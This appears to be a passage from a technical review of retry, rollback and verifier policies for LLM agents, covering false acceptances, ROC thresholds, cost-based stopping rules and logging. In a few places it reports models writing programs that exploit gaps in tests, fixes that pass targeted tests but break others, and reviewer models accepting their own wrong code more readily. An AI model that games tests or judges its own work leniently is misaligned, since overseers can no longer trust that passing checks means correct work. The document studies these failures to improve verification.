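After a rollback, the second model starts from the work the first did before the checkpoint. If that work is correct, switching models may do little harm. In another part of their study, Cuadron and Gupta had eleven models continue from either their own code or code written by human developers, both of which passed all the hidden tests. The models did about as well with either, and the largest difference was 3.6 points. The experiment did not include code from other models, but it suggests that agents can build on unfamiliar work.

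Inheriting a mistake does much more harm. Kimi K3 failed 25.0% of the time when it continued from its own uncorrected failure on the previous request, but 5.6% of the time on the same requests when it started from the developers' correct code. For GPT-6 Astra, the figures were 28.5% and 13.5%. These models were continuing from their own mistakes, but a different model would start from the same faulty code.

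It is therefore better to roll back before switching models than to ask the second model to continue from the failure. If the second model is given the first model's explanation of the task, it may adopt the same misreading, which would remove much of the benefit of switching. A safer handover would include the original instructions and the verified files but leave out the first model's reasoning. None of these experiments compared the two kinds of handover.

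## How does the check that accepts a retry limit recovery?

A retry helps only if the verifier rejects the failed first attempt and accepts a later correct one. Most of the calculations so far assume a perfect verifier, but real verifiers make two kinds of error. A false acceptance lets a wrong result through, so rollback never starts or the retries stop too early. A false rejection discards a correct result, so the agent needs at least one more attempt.

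### The ceiling from false acceptances

Suppose an attempt from some state succeeds with probability θ. The verifier accepts every correct result, but it also accepts a wrong one with probability f. An attempt then has three possible outcomes:

- a correct result that the verifier accepts, with probability θ
- a wrong result that it accepts, with probability (1 − θ)f
- a wrong result that it rejects, with probability (1 − θ)(1 − f).

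Only a rejection leads to another attempt, which starts from the same state with the same probabilities. If retries are unlimited, the verifier eventually accepts something, and the chance that it is correct is

θ / [θ + (1 − θ)f].

No number of retries can raise the success rate above this ceiling, because each retry is another chance for the verifier to accept a wrong result.

In the earlier worked example, 80% of steps are ordinary, with a θ of 0.95, and 20% are hard, with a θ of 0.05. If f is 0.1, unlimited retries end with a correct result on 99.5% of ordinary steps but only 34% of hard ones, or 86% overall. With a perfect verifier, every step would eventually end with a correct result. The table shows what happens to 1,000 steps when f is 0.1.

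| Outcome | One attempt | Unlimited retries |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and accepted | 770 | 865 |
| Wrong but accepted | 23 | 135 |
| Rejected | 207 | 0 |

Of the 207 failed steps that the verifier rejects once, 95 (46%) end correctly after retrying and 112 end as undetected errors. Another 23 failures never lead to a retry. The effective recovery probability, the chance that a failed attempt leads to a correct accepted result, is therefore 95 out of 230, or 41%.

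Accepted results also become less trustworthy with each retry. In this example, 97% of the results the verifier accepts on the first attempt are correct, compared with 72% on the second and 39% on the third. The share falls even though the verifier is no worse, because nearly all the steps remaining by the third attempt are hard, so most of the results it checks are wrong.

False rejections matter too. If the verifier accepts a correct result with probability T instead of always, the ceiling becomes

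Tθ / [Tθ + (1 − θ)f].

When f is zero, false rejections only delay the agent, because it can keep trying until the verifier accepts a correct result. When f is above zero, they also give wrong results more chances to be accepted. If the verifier in the example rejected half of all correct results, 21% of hard steps would end correctly instead of 34%.

### Weak models and weak tests

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured this ceiling for programs written by language models. They used HumanEval, the 164 programming problems on which Chen and colleagues had tested Codex, and MBPP, a set of simple programming tasks. They used each benchmark's original tests as the verifier, then checked whether the accepted programs were correct using a much more thorough extended set of tests.

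In one problem, a program has to return only the positive numbers in a list. One model's program also converted every number to an integer, so 2.5 would become 2. The program still passed because the original tests contained only integers.

All the models date from 2024 or earlier. The strongest was GPT-4o, and the others included Llama 3.1, Phi-3, Cohere's Command models, Code Llama, Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B. Most models generated 200 programs for each HumanEval problem and 50 for each MBPP problem.

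The weaker the model, the larger the share of its accepted programs that were wrong. For many of the weaker models, programs that passed the original tests were correct less often than a single, unchecked program by GPT-4o, so those models could not have matched GPT-4o with any number of retries.

Some of this pattern follows from the formula alone. Suppose the tests miss a quarter of wrong programs, whichever model wrote them. If a model's θ is 0.9, 97% of its accepted programs would be correct, but if its θ is 0.3, only 63% would be. Stroebl and colleagues suggest that weak models also understand the problems less well and write fragile programs that exploit gaps in the tests. They may be right, but a higher share of wrong programs among those accepted is not enough to establish this, because that share would rise anyway as θ fell.

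Test quality mattered a great deal. On 70 of the 150 HumanEval problems analyzed, more than a tenth of the accepted programs were wrong, and the link between weak models and false acceptances was stronger on these problems.

Stroebl and colleagues asked how many attempts are worth making if attempts carry no penalty but accepting a wrong program does. They gave one point for each correct program accepted and deducted up to eight points for each wrong one. With a deduction of four points, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four Llama and Code Llama models they show. With a high enough deduction, it was zero. At low deductions, the best number was much higher for the Code Llama and Command models than for Llama 3.1 70B, and they could not explain why.

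A simplified model in the paper shows why the best number of attempts is so small. It uses figures from Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval, where 58% of problems are easy and 42% are hard. The chance that an attempt is correct, θ, is 0.87 for easy problems and 0.13 for hard ones, and the tests accept a quarter of wrong programs. Out of 100 problems, the first attempt produces about 56 correct accepted programs and 11 wrong ones. A second attempt at the rejected problems adds 8.5 correct and 6.1 wrong, and a third adds 2.8 correct and 3.9 wrong. If accepting a wrong program does as much harm as accepting a correct one does good, the second attempt is helpful overall but the third is harmful.

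These numbers should not carry over to current agents, because models are now far stronger and an agent's job is much longer than a HumanEval problem. But the ceiling still applies to any model whose verifier accepts some wrong results. Ye and colleagues' retried bug fixes showed the same weakness in more recent models, since some fixes passed the tests for the bug but broke other tests.

### Does a stricter check help?

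Many verifiers score each result, and a threshold decides which results pass. Raising the threshold lowers f but also lowers T, because some correct results no longer pass. Plotting T against f for every threshold gives the verifier's receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025) prove in *ROC-n-reroll* that the accuracy of repeated sampling on a given question depends only on θ and this curve.

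A stricter threshold makes the final result more likely to be correct only if it cuts f by a larger factor than T. On a hard step with a θ of 0.05, a T of 1 and an f of 0.1, the agent ends with a correct result 34% of the time and needs about 7 attempts on average. If a stricter threshold halves T to 0.5 but cuts f to 0.01, the agent ends with a correct result 72% of the time but needs about 29 attempts. If it instead halves both T and f, the agent still ends with a correct result 34% of the time but needs twice as many attempts as it did with the original threshold.

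As the threshold rises further, accuracy depends on which results get the verifier's highest scores. Accuracy can reach 100% if only correct results get them, but if some wrong results score just as highly, it levels off below 100%, however many attempts the agent makes.

This makes it hard to predict a verifier's value from a small trial. With a lenient threshold, few attempts are needed and success depends on how well the verifier recognises obviously bad results. A strict threshold requires many attempts, and success depends on how well the verifier separates the best results from convincing errors. These abilities correspond to opposite ends of the ROC curve, and the shape of one end is a poor guide to the other. Dorner and colleagues prove that a verifier's results with few samples are compatible with either perfect accuracy or no further improvement with many samples.

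Their experiments showed the same thing, using Qwen3 and Llama models as verifiers to score answers to school mathematics problems from 0 to 10. On one question, several verifiers did almost equally well when choosing among up to three answers, but their results diverged when there were more. Across a whole benchmark, verifiers with 4 billion and 32 billion parameters gave the same accuracy with few samples and differed only with more.

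Rolling back and retrying until a result passes is at least as accurate as generating a fixed number of results and keeping the highest-scoring one, when both use the same number of attempts on average. The proof assumes that the check's ROC curve is concave, and the advantage disappears as the number of attempts grows.

### Checking every step

A verifier can also check each step as the agent works, which may catch an error before the agent builds on it. But each added check is another chance for the verifier to be wrong. If it wrongly rejects 2% of good steps, it will reject at least one good step in 64% of faultless 50-step runs. With rollback, the agent can redo that step. Some search methods instead discard a low-scoring path permanently, so one wrong verdict can remove the only path that would have worked.

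Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, tested such a method with two models of 7 billion parameters. At each step, a verifier scored several partial solutions, and the search continued only from the highest-scoring ones. On school mathematics problems, search with one type of verifier solved over 20 percentage points more problems than plain sampling when each method produced one complete solution per problem. With 16 solutions per problem, plain sampling solved more. On harder problems, search with another type of verifier solved about 20 percentage points fewer than plain sampling with 32 solutions. In 77–89% of the failed searches they analysed, the model had generated a workable partial solution at some step, but the verifier ranked it too low to be kept.

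The comparison counted a problem as solved if any of the complete solutions was correct, so it assumed a perfect final check. With an imperfect check, plain sampling would lose some of its advantage.

Backtracking can undo a wrong verdict. Tran, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Frontier*, criticise methods that permanently discard partial solutions because of noisy scores, and propose returning to those solutions at random. Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, give a mathematical guarantee for an approach of this kind.

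In the paper's setting, the verifier estimates how likely the model is to complete a partial answer successfully. Standard guided sampling uses these estimates to choose each new piece of the answer and never goes back, so small errors in the estimates can compound as the answer gets longer. The paper's algorithm, VGB, chooses randomly between adding a piece and removing the last one, with probabilities that depend on the estimates for the current partial answer and its possible continuations. If all the estimates are accurate, about half of its moves are removals. If the estimates for the continuations are lower than the current estimate implied, it goes back more often.

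The ability to go back makes late information useful. If a verifier detects a mistake one step after the model makes it, the verifier can't help a method that only moves forward choose its next step, but a method that can go back can use the late verdict to undo the mistake. Agents often need this, because signs of trouble tend to appear well after the decisive error.

Rohatgi and colleagues prove that errors do not compound under VGB if every estimate is within a fixed factor of the truth. With an exact check on the final answer as well, VGB can come as close as desired to the results of a perfect step-by-step verifier. Without that check, some error remains, but it does not grow with the length of the answer.

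The guarantee requires estimates within a fixed factor of the truth, so it does not cover a verifier that wrongly rules out a workable path by scoring it zero. Backtracking also takes many moves. The number needed to produce a complete answer grows with at least the square of the answer's length, which may be acceptable for short text but not for an agent that runs a program at every step.

The experiments were small. In one, a model completed strings of 32 brackets, and VGB combined accuracy and variety better than methods that only moved forward. In another, a model with half a billion parameters wrote short tests for Python functions, and VGB's advantage was less consistent. None of the experiments involved an agent, so it is unclear how much random backtracking would help one.

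### When the verifier shares the agent's blind spots

A verifier's average accuracy can be misleading if its errors are concentrated in the steps where the agent most needs help. Suppose a developer tests a verifier by planting one error in every step of the worked example, and the verifier misses 1% of the errors in ordinary steps and 46% of those in hard steps. The average is 10%, the same f as before, but most real failures occur in hard steps. With unlimited retries, hard steps now end correctly 10% of the time instead of 34%, and the effective recovery probability falls from 41% to 22%.

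A verifier's errors are likely to follow this pattern if it has difficulty with the same things as the agent. In the earlier example of the shop's April sales, the agent reads 03/04 as 4 March instead of 3 April. A verifier that makes the same assumption about the dates will check the calculation, find the same total and approve it. A retry is likely to produce that total again, and the verifier is likely to approve it again.

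At the same average rate, random lapses by the verifier do more harm than a fixed blind spot when retries are unlimited, because each retry gives an error another chance to get through. If the verifier always missed the errors in a tenth of the hard steps and caught every error in the rest, 90% of hard steps would end correctly, compared with 34% when it misses a tenth of errors at random. Developers can reduce random lapses by having the verifier judge the same result several times, though repetition alone will not correct a misreading that the verifier makes every time. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) reports that repeated judgments, finer scores and separate criteria all improve the checking of long agent runs.

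Current models can be poor at this job. In the cross-review experiment in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, ten models judged implementations of programming requests and were right 53% of the time on average. Each model reviewed 2,180 implementations. Half were wrong, and each wrong one had a correct counterpart for the same request from the model that wrote it. The reviewers could write and run tests, and they did not know which model had written the code.

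Seven of the ten models accepted 77–95% of the wrong implementations. The three OpenAI models accepted fewer, but they also rejected 41–58% of the correct ones. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, accepting 77% of wrong implementations and rejecting 8% of correct ones. If it judged every step in the worked example at those rates, unlimited retries would raise the success rate only from 77% to about 78%.

This test was hard because an agent had already submitted the wrong implementations as finished, and had probably fixed many of the obvious mistakes first. Some implementations may also have been wrong only because hidden tests were stricter than the written request, and no reviewer could have known about those extra requirements. The results are therefore a poor guide to how well models find ordinary bugs, but a better one to what a reviewer adds after the agent has checked its own work.

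Several models were more lenient towards their own code. The three OpenAI models accepted 68–82% of their own wrong implementations, compared with 37–52% of other models'. Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 91% of its own and 75% of others'. Shared blind spots would explain this, but the OpenAI models also accepted more of their own correct code, so they may favour solutions that resemble what they would have written. Four of the ten models showed no clear difference.

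### Tests that the agent writes itself

An agent that has misread a request can write tests that contain the same misreading. In the review experiment, nearly all the reviewers' test suites ran and exercised the code, but only 2–13% of the suites, depending on the reviewer, failed the wrong implementation and passed the correct one.

Alejandro Cuadron and Arpit Gupta, who ran the experiment, also had four models write tests from the request alone. The developers' correct code passed these tests in only 30–56% of cases. Wrong code failed them in 13–84% of cases, depending on the model, but this range is very uncertain because it comes from only 7 to 20 projects per model.

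Both error rates matter. GLM-5.2's tests caught 84% of wrong implementations, the highest share of the four, but failed correct code more than half the time. An agent that rolled back whenever those tests failed would discard a lot of good work. Claude Fable 5's tests passed correct code most often, at 56%, but caught only 13% of wrong implementations.

If the agent writes the tests before the code, it cannot fit them to its own solution. This does not help when the request is ambiguous, because the same model will probably interpret it the same way both times. Tests from a person or an existing project are more likely to contain information the agent lacks.

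### Do agents notice that something has gone wrong?

An agent may notice a problem while it works, before any formal check. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, tested whether agents do this by injecting faults into the tools of six models from the Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen families. Some faults produced an error message, such as a timeout. Others silently changed a result, for example by shifting a number by 20–60% or removing an item from a list.

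The agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials with an error message but only 58.8% of trials with a silent change. They also did so in 26.8% of trials where the tool call had worked correctly, so the silent changes raised the rate by only 32 percentage points. Adding an instruction to check every result made no clear difference for the two models that received it.

A separate language model judged from the agents' written responses whether they had noticed, so an agent that noticed but said nothing would count as a miss. The pattern still matters for rollback, because a system that rolls back only after an error message will work best on failures that are already easy to see and may never respond to a wrong value in the expected format.

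### What a reliable verdict is worth

If detection is the main obstacle, telling an agent that it has failed should help even without an explanation. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* tested this on its chains of 20 requests. When an agent's work on a request failed the hidden tests, the agent received one message that verification had failed and had one chance to repair the existing code, without a rollback.

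The message raised the share of newly failing tests that the models fixed from 8–30% to 28–60%. Average chain completion rose from 51% to 59%, with gains of 1 to 22 points for individual models. Giving the agent a fresh start on the same code without the message did not help. The repairs also broke some previously passing tests, and the share of chains in which this happened rose by 3 to 9 points.

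Repeating the message had diminishing returns. GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 repaired about 30% of their failed requests after one message and 54–59% after eight, with little improvement after the fourth. One message that named the failing tests worked about as well as sending the bare message three times.

Many failures persist only because the agent doesn't know about them, and a reliable verdict is enough to fix those. But more than 40% of the two models' failures remained after eight correct verdicts, so better detection alone would not have solved them.

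False alarms did little harm unless they were frequent. Cuadron and Gupta randomly told GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra that correct work had failed. In about 98% of these cases, the work still passed after the unnecessary repair. Rejecting one in ten correct submissions lowered chain completion by at most 2 points, but rejecting half of them removed most of the benefit of the messages.

This suggests that a verifier should reject doubtful work when a repair takes little effort and the agent can keep what it has already done. The same policy could do much more harm with rollback, because a false alarm may discard hours of correct work and the next attempt may fail.

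### Voting when there is no verifier

Without a verifier, a system can run several attempts and return the most common answer. This works if the correct answer is the model's most likely one. Otherwise, more attempts make the vote more likely to pick a wrong answer.

Suppose a model gives the correct answer to a question 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 40% of the time, with its other answers all different. A vote over 100 attempts is right only about 11% of the time, and a vote over 1,000 is almost never right. Yet the correct answer is practically certain to appear among the 100 attempts.

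Bay and Yearick call the difference between pass@k and voting accuracy the identifiability gap. Pass@k keeps rising with more samples, while voting accuracy approaches the share of problems on which the model's most common answer is correct, usually within a few dozen samples.

Voting therefore suffers most from shared blind spots, because the model's own answers are the only check. It is also hard to apply to most agent tasks. Two answers to an arithmetic problem are easy to compare, but two correct repairs to a program may share little code. A system would first need a separate verifier to decide which repairs are equivalent.

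## How many retries are worth making before changing course?

After a failure, an agent can make a plain or informed retry, go back to an earlier checkpoint, hand over to another model or a person, or give up. The best choice depends on the resources each option uses and how likely it is to succeed given the failures so far.

### Comparing the options

Suppose the next attempt costs c and succeeds with probability μ. For a plain retry, μ is the average θ of the states that have failed so far, so it tends to fall with every failure. Each added success costs c/μ on average, and Huang derives the rule that the attempt is worth making only if a success is worth at least that much. If every plain retry costs the same, c/μ never falls as failures accumulate, so once one retry is not worth making, later ones aren't either.

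A similar calculation shows which option to try first. Suppose a system will try one of two options and, if it fails, the other. The options have costs c₁ and c₂ and chances of success p₁ and p₂ after the latest failure. Starting with the first costs c₁ + (1 − p₁)c₂ on average, and starting with the second costs c₂ + (1 − p₂)c₁. If neither attempt affects the other, the chance that at least one succeeds is the same in both orders. The average cost is lower when the system starts with the option that has the higher chance of success per unit of cost, p/c. With three or more options, this rule is a good guide but not always optimal, because each failure also changes the chances of the remaining options.

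The same comparison applies to retrying from an earlier checkpoint. If going back further doubles the resources a retry uses, the agent should try that first only if it more than doubles the chance of success.

### Two models that both average 77%

In the earlier examples, model A succeeds on 95% of ordinary steps and 5% of hard ones, while model B succeeds on 85% of ordinary steps and 45% of hard ones. Suppose an attempt by A costs one unit.

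| Attempts allowed | Steps completed | Average cost if B costs 1 | Average cost if B costs 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 77.0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| A, then A | 81.8% | 1.23 | 1.23 |
| A, then B | 89.0% | 1.23 | 2.15 |
| A, then A, then B | 90.0% | 1.41 | 2.14 |

If the models cost the same, B should make the first retry. After A fails, B succeeds 52% of the time, compared with 21% for A, so the switch adds 7 percentage points.

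If B costs five times as much per attempt as A, it is worth trying A once more before switching, because a success costs 4.8 units from A and 9.6 from B. After a second failure, A's chance of success drops to 6%, which raises its cost per success to 16.7 units. B's is then 11.0, so it is better to switch.

The last two rows show that the extra retry by A is worth making. It uses one unit and has a 21% chance of avoiding a five-unit attempt by B, which saves slightly more than one unit on average. It also completes a few steps that B would have failed.

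With B at this higher price, the system should stop after the first failure if a success is worth less than 4.8 units. If a success is worth between 4.8 and 11.0 units, the system should allow one plain retry and then stop. Above 11.0, it should go on to B.

Suppose B is unavailable, the step has to be done, and a person can always do it for 50 units. A plain retry is then worthwhile if its chance of success is above 2%. In the example, A's chance never falls below 5%, so under this rule the agent would never call the person. But if A's success rate on hard steps were zero instead of 5%, its chance of success would be 16% after one failure and 0.9% after two, and the person should take over after the second failure. Steps that have already failed more than once give the clearest evidence of which case applies.

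### When wrong results get through

A false acceptance can make a retry harmful. Let V be the value of a correct result, L the loss from a wrong one that the verifier accepts, and f the chance that it accepts a wrong result. If it accepts every correct result, an attempt is worth

μV − (1 − μ)fL − c.

Suppose V = 20, L = 60 and f = 0.1, and B still costs five units. After one rejected attempt, another by A is worth −1.6 units and one by B is worth 2.5. The penalty has reversed their order, so B should take over immediately. A's retry would lose value even if it were free, because it produces a correct result 21% of the time and an accepted wrong one 8% of the time, and an accepted wrong result loses three times as much value as a correct one adds.

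### What retries have cost in practice

Huang applied the stopping rule to recorded runs of OpenHands using GPT-5, with four attempts at each of 500 software issues. The success rates of the retries follow from the published completion rates.

| Attempt | Issues completed so far | Success rate of this attempt | Cost per added completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.7% | 60% | $0.70 |
| 2 | 66.1% | 16% | $3.02 |
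| 3 | 68.5% | 7% | $6.96 |
| 4 | 70.0% | 5% | $10.14 |

If a completed issue is worth $5, the agent should make one retry and stop, because the second and third retries lose money. Averages can make those retries look worthwhile. With four attempts allowed, the average cost per completion is only $1.32, and the three retries together cost $4.97 per added completion, just under $5.

Based on the published spending, retries also cost about 16% more than first attempts, presumably because the remaining issues took more work. *Evaluating LLM Agents on Automated Software Analysis Tasks* (2026) reports that failed runs cost 1.27 times as much as successful ones and lasted 4.07 times as long.

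In the bug-fixing experiment by Ye and colleagues, a plain retry with GPT-5.4 mini cost about 2.1 cents, adding the transcript cost another 0.4 cents, and adding a written lesson cost another 0.9. Each solved failure therefore cost about 7.0 cents with a plain retry, 6.4 with the transcript and 8.1 with the lesson. The transcript's small advantage disappears if fixes that broke other tests count as failures. Since these costs differ little, the case for informed retries depends on whether the transcript raises the success rate, which the experiment left uncertain.

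Another option is to keep the model but raise its reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much reasoning it does. Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, used recorded runs on 113 long programming tasks to compare three policies, each with at most one retry. With GPT-5.6 Sol, two low-effort attempts solved 59.6% of tasks at an average cost of $1.69. Raising the effort for the retry solved 76.8% for $3.80, and using high effort both times solved 79.9% for $6.04. Compared with retrying at low effort, raising the effort after a failure cost about $12 per additional success. Using high effort from the start cost about $73 for each success beyond that.

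The result was different for GPT-5.6 Luna, a cheaper model that solved only 2.8% of the tasks in two low-effort attempts. Starting it at high effort cost less than $1 per additional success.

A user's waiting time can matter more than the price of running the agent. When Sun and colleagues valued that time at the average US wage of $33.54 an hour, waiting made up over 80% of the total cost for GPT-5.6 Terra on command-line tasks. This assumes the user does nothing else while the agent works, so the 80% figure is probably too high for most long jobs.

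Sometimes neither a retry nor a switch is likely to help. In *Multi-step SWE* (2026), each model made four attempts at each of 69 long programming tasks, and 38 of them were not solved by any model. On the other tasks, the gain from extra attempts varied by model. Based on the published scores, up to three retries would turn 19% of Gemini 4 Argon's failures into successes, but only 8% of Claude Fable 5.1's.

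### Estimating the inputs from an agent's own logs

To apply the rule, a developer needs the success rate and average cost of each option after one, two and three failures. These can be calculated by recording, for every attempt, the task, the starting checkpoint, the model, the number of earlier failures, the information passed on, the cost and the outcome. The success rate after two failures is then the share of third attempts that succeeded.

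It helps to calculate these rates separately for different types of failure, such as a timeout, a failed test or an exhausted step limit. The types should be based only on information available when the system has to choose whether to retry. "Misread the instructions" is a useful label for research, but it can't be part of a retry rule if someone has to read the whole run to discover it.

If developers retried only the failures that looked promising, the success rate in the logs will overestimate how often retrying the others would work. Randomly assigning a small share of failures to each option would avoid this bias. Someone should also check a sample of accepted retries by hand to estimate f, because the verifier may make more errors on hard steps than on first attempts as a whole.

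Developers who have already run every task several times can simulate a retry policy. Huang takes a task's recorded attempts in every possible order, stops each sequence at the first success or the attempt limit, and averages the results and costs. This works only for plain retries, because no recorded attempt had information about the others.

Estimates of how much later retries help depend on few tasks. With four recorded attempts, the fourth adds a completion only when the other three failed, so only tasks with exactly one success contribute to the estimate. The OpenHands data has about 30 such tasks among its 500 issues.

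Confidence intervals should treat the task as the unit, because attempts at the same task tend to succeed or fail together. One method is to draw tasks at random with replacement, keep all the attempts at each task together, recalculate the success rate, and repeat this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results gives the interval. Ye and colleagues made 181 plain retries on 52 bugs. If those retries were independent, the margin of error on their success rate would be about 7 percentage points. But they found a correlation of 0.37 between retries on the same bug, which raises the margin to roughly 9 points.

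Because of this correlation, a fixed number of attempts gives a more precise estimate of the average success rate when spread over more tasks. In the worked example, the standard error is 3.7 percentage points with ten attempts at each of 100 tasks, but 1.3 points with one attempt at each of 1,000 tasks.

*How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (Zhou, Wen and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect with 16 models on 99 programming problems. For the median model, even unlimited attempts would have narrowed the confidence interval by only 14%. Developers still need some repeated attempts, because a single attempt per task provides no data on retries. Two or three attempts per problem estimated the correlation between outcomes almost as well as five. For measuring a first retry, the best use of a limited budget is therefore to retry many different failures once or twice each.

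### Setting a limit for each step of a long job

In a long job, passing a step is valuable only if the agent can also finish the rest. If five similar steps remain and the agent completes each 82.8% of the time, as in the worked example with three attempts, it will finish all five 39% of the time. A retry at the current step is then worth at most 39% of the job's value, less the cost of the remaining work.

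*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* gives a lower bound on success for such jobs. The agent makes up to R attempts at each of N steps, keeps the first result that the verifier accepts, and abandons the job if it rejects all R. Suppose that, at any step the agent reaches without an earlier mistake, the verifier rejects an attempt with probability at most q and at most a share α of the results it accepts are wrong. The agent then finishes the whole job correctly with probability at least

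[(1 − q^R)(1 − α)]^N.

The proof assumes that attempts are independent and identically distributed given the history, so it covers plain retries but not informed ones, where a rejected attempt changes what the agent does next.

With 100 steps, up to 12 attempts per step (R = 12), q = 0.5 and α = 0.0002, the lower bound on the success rate is 95.6%. Allowing more attempts reduces q^R but not α. Guaranteeing a 95% success rate over 100 steps therefore requires that fewer than about one in 1,950 accepted results be wrong, however many times the agent retries.

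The bound is easy to misuse because q must be at least the rejection rate of the hardest step, not the average. In the worked example with a perfect verifier, the average rejection rate is 0.23. Using that as q for ten steps with three attempts each gives an 88% chance of success, the same overestimate as the usual retry formula, when the actual chance is 15%. The correct q is 0.95, which makes the bound practically zero. Guaranteeing a 95% chance of success over 100 such steps would require allowing 148 attempts per step, so it would be better to find another way through the hard ones.

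### Temporary faults call for a different rule

Some failures provide almost no evidence about an agent's chance of success. Panigrahy, Abkin and colleagues (2026), in *Repeating Work Can Lower Energy per Successful Goal in LLM Agents*, interrupted an agent with temporary faults such as tool errors, timeouts and rate limits. They used 30 tasks that the model, Qwen3 30B, had completed in all three trial runs. After each fault, the agent restarted the task, continued from the point of interruption with an error notice, or rolled back to the start of the current user request.

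They compared the energy used per correctly completed task,

(S + R)/p,

where S is the energy used before the fault, R the energy used afterwards and p the chance of finishing correctly. After early faults, restarting used 22% less energy per success than resuming, because it succeeded in 112 of 120 runs instead of 91 and had little work to repeat. After late faults, resuming used 24% less than restarting.

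Rollback had the lowest observed energy per success after both early and late tool faults, although its lead over the next best option was within the margin of error. After a late tool fault, for example, rollback used more energy per run than resuming (1,295 joules versus 1,208) but less per success, because it succeeded in 27 of 30 runs rather than 24.

Including S makes sense for a system that must complete a set number of interchangeable tasks, because each failure wastes the earlier work and requires a replacement task. When deciding about one particular task, S has already been used and should not affect the choice. In that case, rollback used an extra 87 joules per run and raised the success rate by 10 percentage points, which works out to 870 joules for each additional success.

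These results don't carry over to an agent's own errors. The faults came from outside and went away, and the model could reliably do the tasks, so restarting after an early fault succeeded 93% of the time. When GPT-5.4 mini had failed to fix a bug by itself, a plain retry succeeded only 30% of the time. A system should therefore use separate success rates for the two situations. Retrying makes sense after a temporary fault, perhaps with a short wait first, but when the agent's own work fails repeatedly, there is reason to change something.

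Even for temporary faults, automatic retries may not help. In *Knowing When to Stop* (2026), coding agents faced temporary failures of their sandbox, the isolated environment where they run code. The agents recovered in all 102 runs without automatic retries, and adding up to two retries did not significantly change how many tasks they completed.

After a timeout, the system also has to determine whether the first action took effect. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) counts a retry as justified only if there is proof that the action did not run, or if the service guarantees to recognise a repeated request by its reference key, in which case the agent must reuse the same key. In one test, GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra reused it in all 40 of their decisions. GPT-5.6 Luna did so in 39 of 40 when a second, incorrect key was described as an "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when that key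 was described as a "Candidate recovery key".
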